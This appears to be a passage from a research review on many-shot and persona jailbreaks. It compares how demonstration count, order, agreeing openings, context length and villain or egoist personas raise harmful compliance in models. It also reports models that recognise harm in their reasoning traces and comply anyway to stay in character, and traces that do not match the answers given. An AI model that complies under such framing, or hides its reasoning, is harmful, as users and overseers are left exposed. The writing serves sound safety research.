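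Some later models are much harder to jailbreak with demonstrations. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, showed "only minor susceptibility" to many-shot jailbreaking on harmful requests. On maths problems, however, longer many-shot attacks still succeeded more often than shorter ones. The models were evidently still learning from examples, so their resistance to harmful requests may owe more to safety training on them.

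*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with 32 to 256 demonstrations before adding a defence. Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable, and the attack's success rate on it peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. For Qwen 2.5 7B the rate rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Two much larger models resisted better but still became more vulnerable as the prompts grew. With 256 demonstrations, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

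The same paper gives rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is unclear how many demonstrations were used. The table lists 32 demonstrations for all results, while the text gives 64 for Llama's 63.5% rate and 256 for Qwen's 39.5% rate.

Larger models are not always more vulnerable in these results. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Anil and colleagues compared sizes within one family, whereas the models here also differ in their safety training. Better safety training could outweigh any advantage a large model has in learning from demonstrations.

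A small model can also resist harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel gave four open models between 4 and 128 demonstrations, presented as earlier turns in the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B complied more often as the harmful share of the demonstrations rose. Compliance stayed low and barely changed for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller than two of those three. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically against many-shot jailbreaking, but they had no direct evidence.

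### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues prepared three sets of harmful demonstrations with different average lengths, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 of them filled the same 128,000 tokens. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the total length and much less on the number of demonstrations.

They then replaced the harmful questions and answers with harmless ones, which often worked as well and, on the Llama models, worked better. Ordinary prose and meaningless filler could also raise the attack's success rate. As prompts got longer, the success rate commonly rose early, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, a pattern that a single power law can't describe.

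These results don't rule out an effect of harmful demonstrations, because most of the prompts also told the model to take on a malicious role. The filler may have made the model more likely to follow that instruction, in which case the experiment partly tested a role-play jailbreak in a long context. When the instruction was harmless, the attacks mostly failed, although their success rate still tended to rise near the maximum length. Dai and Patel used demonstrations alone and found that, on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful ones made a clear difference when the total number stayed the same.

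Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning. Harmful demonstrations raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones had little effect, as expected from in-context learning. After tuning, the model resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Safety training may have reduced the effect of harmful examples while leaving another weakness that appears in long contexts. All of these comparisons used 50 requests, so small differences in success rates mean little.

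Longer contexts can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents (models that use software tools) and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell sharply as the padding grew, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to about half the starting rate according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

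Fewer refusals did not mean more harm in this experiment. By 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's score had fallen to zero even on harmless tasks, so it could not complete harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues think some of the added refusals had causes other than safety training, and a model that can no longer follow its task might well refuse it.

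Length can also matter because longer inputs may contain a larger share of harmless text. *LongGuard* (2026) separates this dilution from length itself in tests of guardrail models, which screen text for unsafe content. When harmless filler surrounded the unsafe text, the guardrails caught 76% of unsafe inputs at about 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000. When repeated copies of the unsafe text filled the same space, they still caught about two-thirds at 32,000 tokens, so dilution caused more of the drop than length did. Guardrails classify text and don't answer requests, so the result may not carry over to refusals, but the same comparison would work on a model that answers.

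A model that resists planted demonstrations may still give less safe responses in a long conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user talks with a model for up to about 100 turns, and the model's own earlier answers become part of the context. GPT-OSS-20B, which had barely responded to demonstrations, gave fewer and fewer safe responses as these conversations went on. On one opening prompt, its rate of safe responses fell to 28%. The simulated user's messages generally became safer meanwhile, so harsher requests alone can't easily explain the decline, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show the accumulated context is the only cause.

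## What does a model learn from the demonstrations it sees?

Harmful demonstrations could make a model comply for at least three reasons. The model might learn that the assistant in this conversation does whatever users ask. It might learn, more narrowly, that this assistant answers harmful requests. Or it might only copy the form of the earlier answers, such as an opening phrase that agrees to help, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow.

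These explanations make different predictions about harmless demonstrations. If the model learns a general habit of complying, every harmless example should strengthen it, because an assistant that explains how to prune roses is also doing what the user asked. If the model learns only how this assistant treats harmful requests, harmless examples should have no effect. If only the form of the demonstrations matters, harmless answers should work as well as harmful ones, provided they have the same form.

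### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel tested these predictions by mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations in controlled proportions. They sent each harmful request twice to each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B), with a different random draw of demonstrations each time, for 2,808 responses per condition. The harmless demonstrations in the main experiments used everyday chat requests. A version of GPT-OSS-20B altered to stop refusing wrote the answers in all the demonstrations. By default, the harmless demonstrations came before the harmful ones.

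With *N*_b as the number of harmless (benign) demonstrations and *N*_h as the number of harmful ones, Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What determines the compliance rate | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total count | *N*_b + *N*_h | Replacing harmless examples with harmful ones changes nothing |
| Harmful count | *N*_h alone | Adding harmless examples changes nothing |
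| Joint count | *N*_b and *N*_h, with separate effects | Adding harmless examples raises compliance (amplification) or lowers it (dilution) |

To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers fixed the total number of demonstrations at values from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. These three models were therefore not just learning that the assistant complies.

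The pattern held when the researchers replaced the everyday requests with harmless ones that sound risky, and when they used harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept the sentence structure (for example, how to build a PC instead of a bomb). Differences in topic or phrasing therefore can't easily explain the result. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, which showed no significant differences with the rewritten requests.

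### What 31 harmless examples do to the odds

Next, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They summarised the results with a logistic regression, where *P* is the probability of compliance:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ log(*N*_h + 1) + β₂ log(*N*_b + 1)

The fraction on the left is the odds of compliance. A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1, and a 75% chance to odds of 3. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of harmless demonstrations. It is positive if they cause amplification, negative if they cause dilution, and about zero if the harmful-count hypothesis is right.

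Dai and Patel don't state the base of the logarithms. Logistic regression conventionally uses natural logarithms, and on that assumption adding *N*_b harmless examples multiplies the odds by (*N*_b + 1) raised to the power β₂. For Llama, β₂ is −0.178. Going from 0 to 31 harmless examples raises *N*_b + 1 from 1 to 32, and the natural logarithm of 32 is 3.47. The log-odds therefore change by −0.178 × 3.47, or −0.62, which multiplies the odds by about 0.54. (If the logarithms of the counts were to base 10, the multiplier would be about 0.77, a smaller effect in the same direction.)

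The table repeats the calculation for each model, including two earlier training stages of OLMo. The last column shows how a compliance rate of 50%, chosen only for illustration, would change.

| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | 0.54 | 35% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, final version | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 | 49% |
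| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 | 53% |
| OLMo, after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | 1.38 | 58% |
| OLMo, after preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | 0.96 | 49% |

So harmless examples lower refusals in some models and at some stages of training, and raise them in others. The dilution in Llama was strong enough that, with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, the model's compliance rate was 10.5 points below the 33.8% it had with no demonstrations. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller. From that model's baseline of 10.3%, 31 harmless examples would add about one point.

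Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary exchanges strengthen the persona of a "helpful and harmless assistant" in Llama and Gemma. They didn't measure the persona, though, and each added example also made the prompt longer, so length could explain part of the drop. In Kim and colleagues' tests, harmless examples had the opposite effect on Llama models, but most of those prompts also assigned a malicious role.

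All these figures depend on a single judge, WildGuard, and measure willingness to answer rather than useful harmful help.

### Training changes the effect

OLMo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning alone, adding harmless examples to the prompt increased compliance with harmful requests, as would be expected if the model had learned a general habit of complying. The effect was no longer detectable after direct preference optimisation (DPO). A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not bring the effect back.

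Supervised fine-tuning may have left refusal linked to general cooperativeness, and preference optimisation may have then separated the two. The comparison shows at which stage the change happened, but not what caused it. It also covers only one family of models, because few developers release intermediate checkpoints.

Experiments on very small models give some independent evidence that supervised fine-tuning and DPO act differently. Arora and colleagues trained models on artificial text from five sources, then used further training to favour one source over the others. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the probability the model initially gave each source. DPO also changed the model's predictions within each source, including the favoured one. The experiments did not involve refusals, so the parallel with OLMo is loose.

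### Recent examples count for more

The order of the demonstrations had a large effect on compliance. Dai and Patel compared five arrangements of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples. Compliance was highest when all the harmful examples came immediately before the real request, and lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order. It was lowest when the harmful examples came at the start or in the middle, with harmless ones after them. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance again barely changed.

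Putting the harmful examples first gave almost the same result as putting them in the middle. Compliance seems to depend on whether some of them are close to the request. When three-quarters of the examples were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often when they alternated with the others (72.5%) than when they came last (68.3%), perhaps because alternating also left many harmful examples near the end.

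The main experiments put the harmful examples last, which was usually the arrangement most favourable to the jailbreak. In Llama and Gemma, the harmless examples diluted the jailbreak's effect even though they were furthest from the request. A test that puts harmful examples only at the start of a conversation could make the same model look considerably safer.

### Copying the form without complying

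To test the role of form, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase agreeing to help, and counted how often each model copied them. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful examples, Llama learned the form of the answers even when it refused. It began 86.9% of its refusals with the neutral label when the examples used that label, and 51.5% with the agreeing phrase when they used that phrase.

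The difference between copying form and complying was even clearer when the share of harmful demonstrations varied. Llama copied the neutral label in 86% to 92% of its responses whether a quarter, half or three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful. Over the same range, its compliance rate in prompts without the label rose from 10.5 percentage points below the baseline to 17 above it.

Gemma, by contrast, used the agreeing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals, and it almost never put the neutral label on a refusal either. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides the format set by the demonstrations. GPT-OSS-20B also tended to ignore the format and give a standard refusal.

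The form of the demonstrations also matters. Adding the agreeing phrase to them raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, in which an agreeable opening makes a refusal less likely to follow. Some of the rise could also be error by the judge, which had to label many responses that opened with agreement and then refused. In Gemma, the same phrase lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points, which competing objectives would not predict. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the way it normally begins an answer.

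### The same text as an example or as a quotation

Harmful answers in the context may have little effect if the prompt presents them as something to read. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* using emergent misalignment, in which bad examples on one subject lead a model to give bad answers on others. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in the context, then asked a question that was usually about something else. The advice appeared either as an assistant's answers in example exchanges or as excerpts from documents.

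Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often after the example exchanges than after the excerpts, although both contained the same advice word for word. With the excerpts, the rate stayed below 1%. One user described feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off the user's existing social support when given the example exchanges, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community when given the excerpts.

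The question-and-answer format alone did not cause the difference. When Liu and colleagues kept that format but labelled the exchanges as negative examples or other people's cases, the effect disappeared. When they kept the document format but asked the model to continue in the same manner, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice of matching length. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this pattern.

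In some models, the effect depended on the text's apparent source. Given a cue to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared as its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time when the same advice appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini continued the pattern in both cases.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. The final questions were harmless, so the study measured the spread of bad advice rather than the loss of refusals. Its results also differ from many-shot jailbreaking in that the financial examples had the strongest effect on Gemini when there were two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer contexts as the model began to refuse.

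### Demonstrations as evidence

Several of these findings fit the Bayesian account that Arora and colleagues used to derive their formula. In that account, demonstrations are evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Most documents are coherent, so a text that begins as a recipe usually continues as one. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the kind of document from its opening. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the same inference produces in-context learning. In their account, the model infers what the examples in a prompt have in common, which they call a latent concept, and continues the text to match.

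In this account, an example is evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. Both an ordinary assistant and one that answers harmful requests would explain how to prune roses. If they were equally likely to do so, the explanation would not change the odds of the harmful assistant, which matches the result for the final version of OLMo. But a conversation about roses may be slightly more typical of an ordinary assistant. If each such exchange were 0.98 times as likely with the harmful assistant as with the ordinary one, 31 of them would multiply the odds of the harmful assistant by 0.98³¹, or about 0.53, which is close to the figure for Llama.

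Amplification would follow if the hypothesis were an assistant that obeys every request. The account can therefore fit all three results, which is also its weakness here. Predicting the effect of harmless examples would require knowing beforehand which hypotheses a particular model distinguishes and what probability it assigns to each example under them.

This account would also explain the contrast between examples and quotations, since a quoted harmful document is poor evidence of how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues describe a parallel in training, where teaching a model to write insecure code when users ask for ordinary code can make it more broadly misaligned. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it is then no longer evidence of a malicious character.

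Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn the Bayesian idea into a formula for the log-odds that a model shows a given trait after *N* demonstrations of it:

log-odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, usually negative for a trait that post-training suppresses. The middle term is the change to that starting point from activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to push its output towards the trait. The strength of the push is *m*, and the model's sensitivity to it is *a*. The last term is the evidence from the demonstrations. γ sets its overall strength, and α makes each further example count for less.

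Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 1.5, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The probability of the trait is about 5% after 4 demonstrations, 50% after 16 and 95% after 36. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds would reduce the number of demonstrations needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism and up to 128 demonstrations. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. This result shows how well the formula predicts the effect of new steering strengths, not whether it can forecast long prompts from short ones. Because every demonstration in a persona test pointed towards the same trait and the questions needed only a yes or no, the tests don't show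 how the formula would handle mixed examples or requests for detailed harmful help.

The effect of example order is a problem for the simplest Bayesian account. If the examples are interchangeable, a Bayesian learner should draw the same conclusion from them in any order, yet order alone changed Gemma's compliance rate by 35 points. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a model generates extra examples itself before making a prediction, the prediction should stay the same on average, because the model has received no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some experiments on artificial data, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

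Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that sensitivity to order is a matter of degree. They measure how much it worsens a model's predictions and trace it to how models represent each token's position. A model's predictions could then be roughly Bayesian when averaged over many orders, even if they aren't for any single prompt.

Turns in a conversation may not be interchangeable. If an assistant can change its behaviour partway through, its latest answers are the best guide to its next one, so a Bayesian learner should give them more weight. The order effect in jailbreaks therefore counts against versions of the Bayesian account that treat the assistant's character as fixed, but not against every version.

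### Induction heads

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but not which parts of the model compute it. A second account begins with attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens as it predicts the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, they make B more likely. In a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat", for example, they make "sat" more likely after a second "The cat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

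Experiments that disable induction heads support part of this claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the outputs of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than it had with the heads intact. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

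Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate, may be involved as well as induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that the two mechanisms are distinct but correlated in the models studied, all of which are small by current standards.

Literal copying would explain why Llama repeated the opening of the demonstrated answers even when it refused, but not why Gemma dropped the opening from its refusals. If the copied pattern were just "a request, then an answer", harmless examples should work as well as harmful ones, and in Llama, OLMo and Gemma they did not. To fit those results, the attention heads would have to respond to something more abstract, such as whether the earlier request was harmful. Even matching harmful requests to harmful answers would not by itself explain why harmless examples made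 Llama and Gemma refuse more often.

Dai and Patel cite work by Halawi and colleagues that linked the influence of false demonstrations to "false induction heads", which copy misleading answers late in a model's processing. This suggests how bad examples could affect an answer, but copying a wrong label is much simpler than producing several paragraphs of harmful help. The experiment that disabled induction heads used artificial sequences, so it remains unknown whether disabling them would stop a many-shot jailbreak.

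## Which personas make a model less safe, and which make it safer?

A persona prompt describes who the model should be, whereas demonstrations show it how an assistant behaves. Role-play got its reputation for weakening safety from DAN and its imitators, which were characters designed to break rules. A model playing a conscientious character might refuse more often than it would with no persona. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MD-Trace, a benchmark that compares heroes with villains.

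### Eighty characters at four moral levels

The characters come from Moral RolePlay, a dataset that Yi, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025). It sorts fictional characters into four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. Egoists put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Qin and colleagues took 20 characters from each level and paired each one with five harmful requests that suited the character's abilities and story. Human reviewers checked that the 400 pairings made sense.

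Eight models received every case in three forms: the request alone, the request with a persona, and the persona with the request rewritten as a scene from the character's life, keeping the same harmful goal. The requests already used persuasion, such as appeals to logic or authority, and Qwen3-32B complied with 58% of them without a persona. MD-Trace therefore measures what a persona adds to persuasion, and because compliance starts high, a persona could lower it as well as raise it.

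GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. Its verdicts agreed closely with the labels that two of the researchers independently gave to 200 responses (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On 400 cases, a second judge model gave an average success rate of 39.2%, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 38.5%.

The table shows the attack success rate for the request alone and for each kind of character in the rewritten scenarios.

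| Model | Request alone | Moral paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
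| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

Playing a moral paragon made harmful compliance less common in seven of the eight models. Playing an egoist made it more common in all eight, though by less than two points in Doubao. Role-play therefore doesn't always weaken safety. Depending on the character, it lowered Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful compliance by 42 points or raised it by 28.

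Each figure for a character type comes from about 100 responses spread over only 20 characters, so the gap between Qwen3-32B's 84% for egoists and 86% for villains may be chance. The 57-point jump from flawed but good characters to egoists is much too large to be chance.

Part of that jump may come from uneven spacing between the levels. Yi and colleagues' test set has 200 characters at each level. Traits they class as positive occur 521 times among the flawed but good characters, 81 times among the egoists and 34 times among the villains. By that count, egoists are much closer to villains than to flawed but good characters, although negative traits rise more evenly across the levels.

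Yi and colleagues studied how faithfully models portray characters and found the largest drop in fidelity at the same boundary. The average score fell from 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists, then only to 2.62 for villains. Models play egoists badly yet comply with more harmful requests when playing them. These findings are compatible because the portrayal score penalises faults such as replacing subtle manipulation with shouting, and a crudely played villain can still give harmful instructions.

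### Separating the persona from the scenario

Qin and colleagues measured the persona's effect by adding it to the bare request, and the scenario's effect by then rewriting the request. They report the split for two models, shown here as changes in attack success rate in percentage points:

| Character | Qwen3-32B: persona | Qwen3-32B: scenario | DeepSeek-V3.2: persona | DeepSeek-V3.2: scenario |
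| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral paragon | −18 | −24 | −32 | +2 |
| Flawed but good | −18 | −13 | −25 | +6 |
| Egoist | +19 | +7 | +24 | +8 |
| Villain | +32 | −4 | +29 | +9 |

With the moral paragon persona, Qwen3-32B fell from 58% to 40%, and then to 16% with the scenario. For egoists and villains, the persona accounted for most of the increase in both models. The scenario amplified the persona's effect in only five of the table's eight cases, although Qin and colleagues conclude that it generally does so. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the scenario slightly weakened good characters' protective effect, and in Qwen3-32B it added nothing to the effect of villains.

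Some models in the full results behaved quite differently. CoSER-8B, a model trained for role-play, complied with 3% of requests with only a villain persona and 40% once the scenario was added. Even with moral paragon personas, adding the scenario raised its compliance rate from 2% to 12%. In Llama 3.1 70B, a villain persona alone lowered the compliance rate from 56% to 36%, and adding the scenario raised it to 57%. Testing only personas would have suggested that villain personas make Llama safer. The benchmark never tests a scenario without a persona, so it can't show the effect of scenarios alone.

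Each character had its own requests, so the villains might have received ones the model was less likely to refuse. Two checks on Qwen3-32B provide evidence against this. Without a persona, the model complied with 60% of each set of requests. When the researchers swapped the sets, it complied with 18% of the villains' requests while playing a paragon and 59% of the paragons' requests while playing a villain.

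The swap is evidence that the characters differ in their effect, but 59% is no higher than the rate with no persona. The villains' rate on their own requests was also 59% in this check, far below the 90% in the main results for the same persona-only condition. Qin and colleagues caution against merging the two sets of figures. Taken alone, the check suggests that good characters made Qwen3-32B safer and that villains made little difference.

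### Recognising the risk and complying anyway

Four of the models write out their reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. Qin and colleagues examined the traces and found that role-play often works without hiding the harm in a request from the model. In many traces, the model identified the request as harmful, reasoned that staying in character required an answer, and then complied. The researchers call this "knowing-but-doing".

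Qin and colleagues took their categories from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people justify harmful conduct while still thinking well of themselves. One of Bandura's eight mechanisms is moral justification, which means presenting harm as serving a higher purpose. They adapted it to mean arguing that the model must comply to stay faithful to its character. The excuse that the scene is only fiction appeared in no more than about 8% of any model's traces.

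The next table covers villains in rewritten scenarios. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the minimum share of cases in which the model's trace named the risk and its answer still complied. If 66% of Qwen3-32B's traces named the risk and 86% of its answers complied, both must have happened in at least 52% of cases (66 + 86 − 100).

| Model | Trace names the risk | Trace justifies compliance by the role | Answer complies | Names the risk and complies, at least |
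| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% | 0% |

The pattern is common, but less so than the paper's headline figure implies. According to the introduction, the model identified the harm and then gave a justification in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks. But in the published rates, 92% is the share of all Qwen3-32B's villain cases that contained a justification, whether or not the trace named the risk. Recognition and justification appeared together in between 58% and 66% of those cases. In about a third of the cases, the model never mentioned the risk and may simply have failed to notice it.

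Qwen3-8B justified compliance in 94% of traces but complied in 74% of cases, so in at least a fifth of cases it justified giving the harmful help but didn't give it. Some of these justifications may be ordinary planning for the role, since playing a villain can involve considering what the villain would do.

*HarmThoughts* (2026) describes similar behaviour, with models suppressing an initial refusal and rationalising compliance over several steps of reasoning. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which simulated users in a personal crisis, also found that recognising the crisis was a poor safeguard. Among general-purpose models, recognition correlated only weakly with fewer harmful responses (−0.165). Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of trials, yet 82.5% of its trials contained at least five harmful elements.

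### Does the reasoning cause the answer?

A trace is text the model generates, and it may not describe the process that produced the answer. The persona might make compliance likely from the start, and the model might then write the kind of justification such a character would give. Traces and answers can also disagree. *Chain of Risk* (2026) documents "escape" cases, in which harmless-looking reasoning precedes an unsafe answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) gives an example in which the model planned in its trace to avoid harmful content, then supplied it in the answer. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-8B did the reverse, working through harmful details in its trace and then refusing.

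Qin and colleagues hid the final answers and had a separate judge predict from the reasoning traces alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5% of the time. The traces therefore contain information about the outcome, but they may not cause it, because a persona could shape both. A stronger test would be to remove the justification from a trace and see whether the answer changed.

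The type of justification did help predict the outcome. On Qwen3-32B, the MD-Trace labels separated successes from failures better than a simple label for whether the model had kept to its persona, scoring 0.84 versus 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Personas can affect a model's safety even when it shows no reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B produced no reasoning trace, yet its attack success rate was 41 points higher when it played egoists than when it played flawed but good characters. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they can only infer the mechanism from behaviour in such models. They describe traces in general as proxies for the decision that give no direct access to the model's internal state.

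### Models that drop the character

Among the models with visible reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the risk most often, and villain personas lowered its attack success rate from 10.5% to 4.0%. With a villain persona and no scenario, it complied with none of the requests. Harmful demonstrations had also barely affected this model in Dai and Patel's tests.

When GPT-OSS-20B refused, it usually dropped the role. Qin and colleagues scored role fidelity by whether a response kept the character's manner of speaking and values and stayed in character under pressure. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.16 out of 1 in the rewritten scenarios, while the other models scored between 0.28 and 0.39. Qin and colleagues suggest that it leaves the role before any role-based justification can arise, so its low rate of justification doesn't contradict their account of the other models. The fidelity scores are uncertain,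 because Qwen3-8B averages 0.39 in one set of results and 0.95 in another that uses held-out cases from the same benchmark.

Other models besides GPT-OSS-20B have resisted evil roles. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), an evil persona set by prompt alone produced no compliance with the harmful requests, because the model kept returning to its safety-trained character. *RoleCDE* (2026) found that when a role's values conflicted with ordinary morality in a dilemma, several mainstream models usually made the moral choice, even with explicit instructions about the role. Making a moral choice in a dilemma is different from refusing a harmful request, but the result is evidence against assuming that a model adopts the values of a character it plays.

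### Ordinary roles and longer conversations

Few real system prompts tell a model to play a villain. In *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, Cao (2026) compared the effects of rule-breaking roles, ordinary professions and personality traits such as agreeableness on three small open models. Cao counted how often adding a role or trait changed a model's decision to refuse or answer the same request. This count can reveal effects that don't show up in the refusal rate, which stays the same if a persona causes ten new refusals and removes ten old ones.

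On average, a role or trait reversed 9% to 18% of decisions on harmful requests and 11% to 21% on harmless ones, depending on the model. Ordinary professions and personality traits contributed to these reversals, as did rule-breaking roles. The reversals went in both directions, so these figures alone don't show a loss of safety. But personas reversed an average of about 14% of Gemma 4 E2B's decisions on plainly malicious requests, and nearly all of these reversals must have been lost refusals, because the model refused 99 of the 100 requests without a persona.

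A persona can also make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) told models to act as a "Safety Monitor", which raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. A shorter description of the role gave about half that gain. The refusal rate stayed at 0% in models whose further training on reasoning had removed their safety training. Hu and colleagues infer that a persona can strengthen only behaviour that a model has already learned. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a "safe role" into the model, and cite earlier work in which positive personas set by prompt gave only limited protection.

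Some of the effect may come from assigning the model any identity at all. In simulated psychology experiments, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that both personas it tested sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Both included personality traits, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a name alone would have done the same.

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* that personas found by automated search cut refusal rates by 50–70% across several models, but on GPT-4o the personas alone barely increased harmful answers. Cao also counted refusals, which don't show whether the answers were harmful, whereas the MD-Trace judge checked for compliance with the harmful request.

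Good characters protected models in MD-Trace, but they may not do so when developers train a character into a model's weights. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that training Llama 3 8B on ten roles lowered the model's average safety score from 95.1 to 83.3. The paper's examples of models that stopped refusing a request include one trained to speak as Stephen Hawking, whom the paper classes as a positive character.

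The MD-Trace results are also limited because the benchmark uses fixed cases and doesn't follow a character over several turns. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's expressed personality can shift with the conversation history, but it measured traits, not refusals. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested safety directly, in conversations of up to seven turns with ten role-play models. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so at the model's first answer, and 44% after the third turn. A character that refuses a harmful request at first may therefore still give unsafe answers later.

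## Do ordinary justifications lower refusals without a persona?

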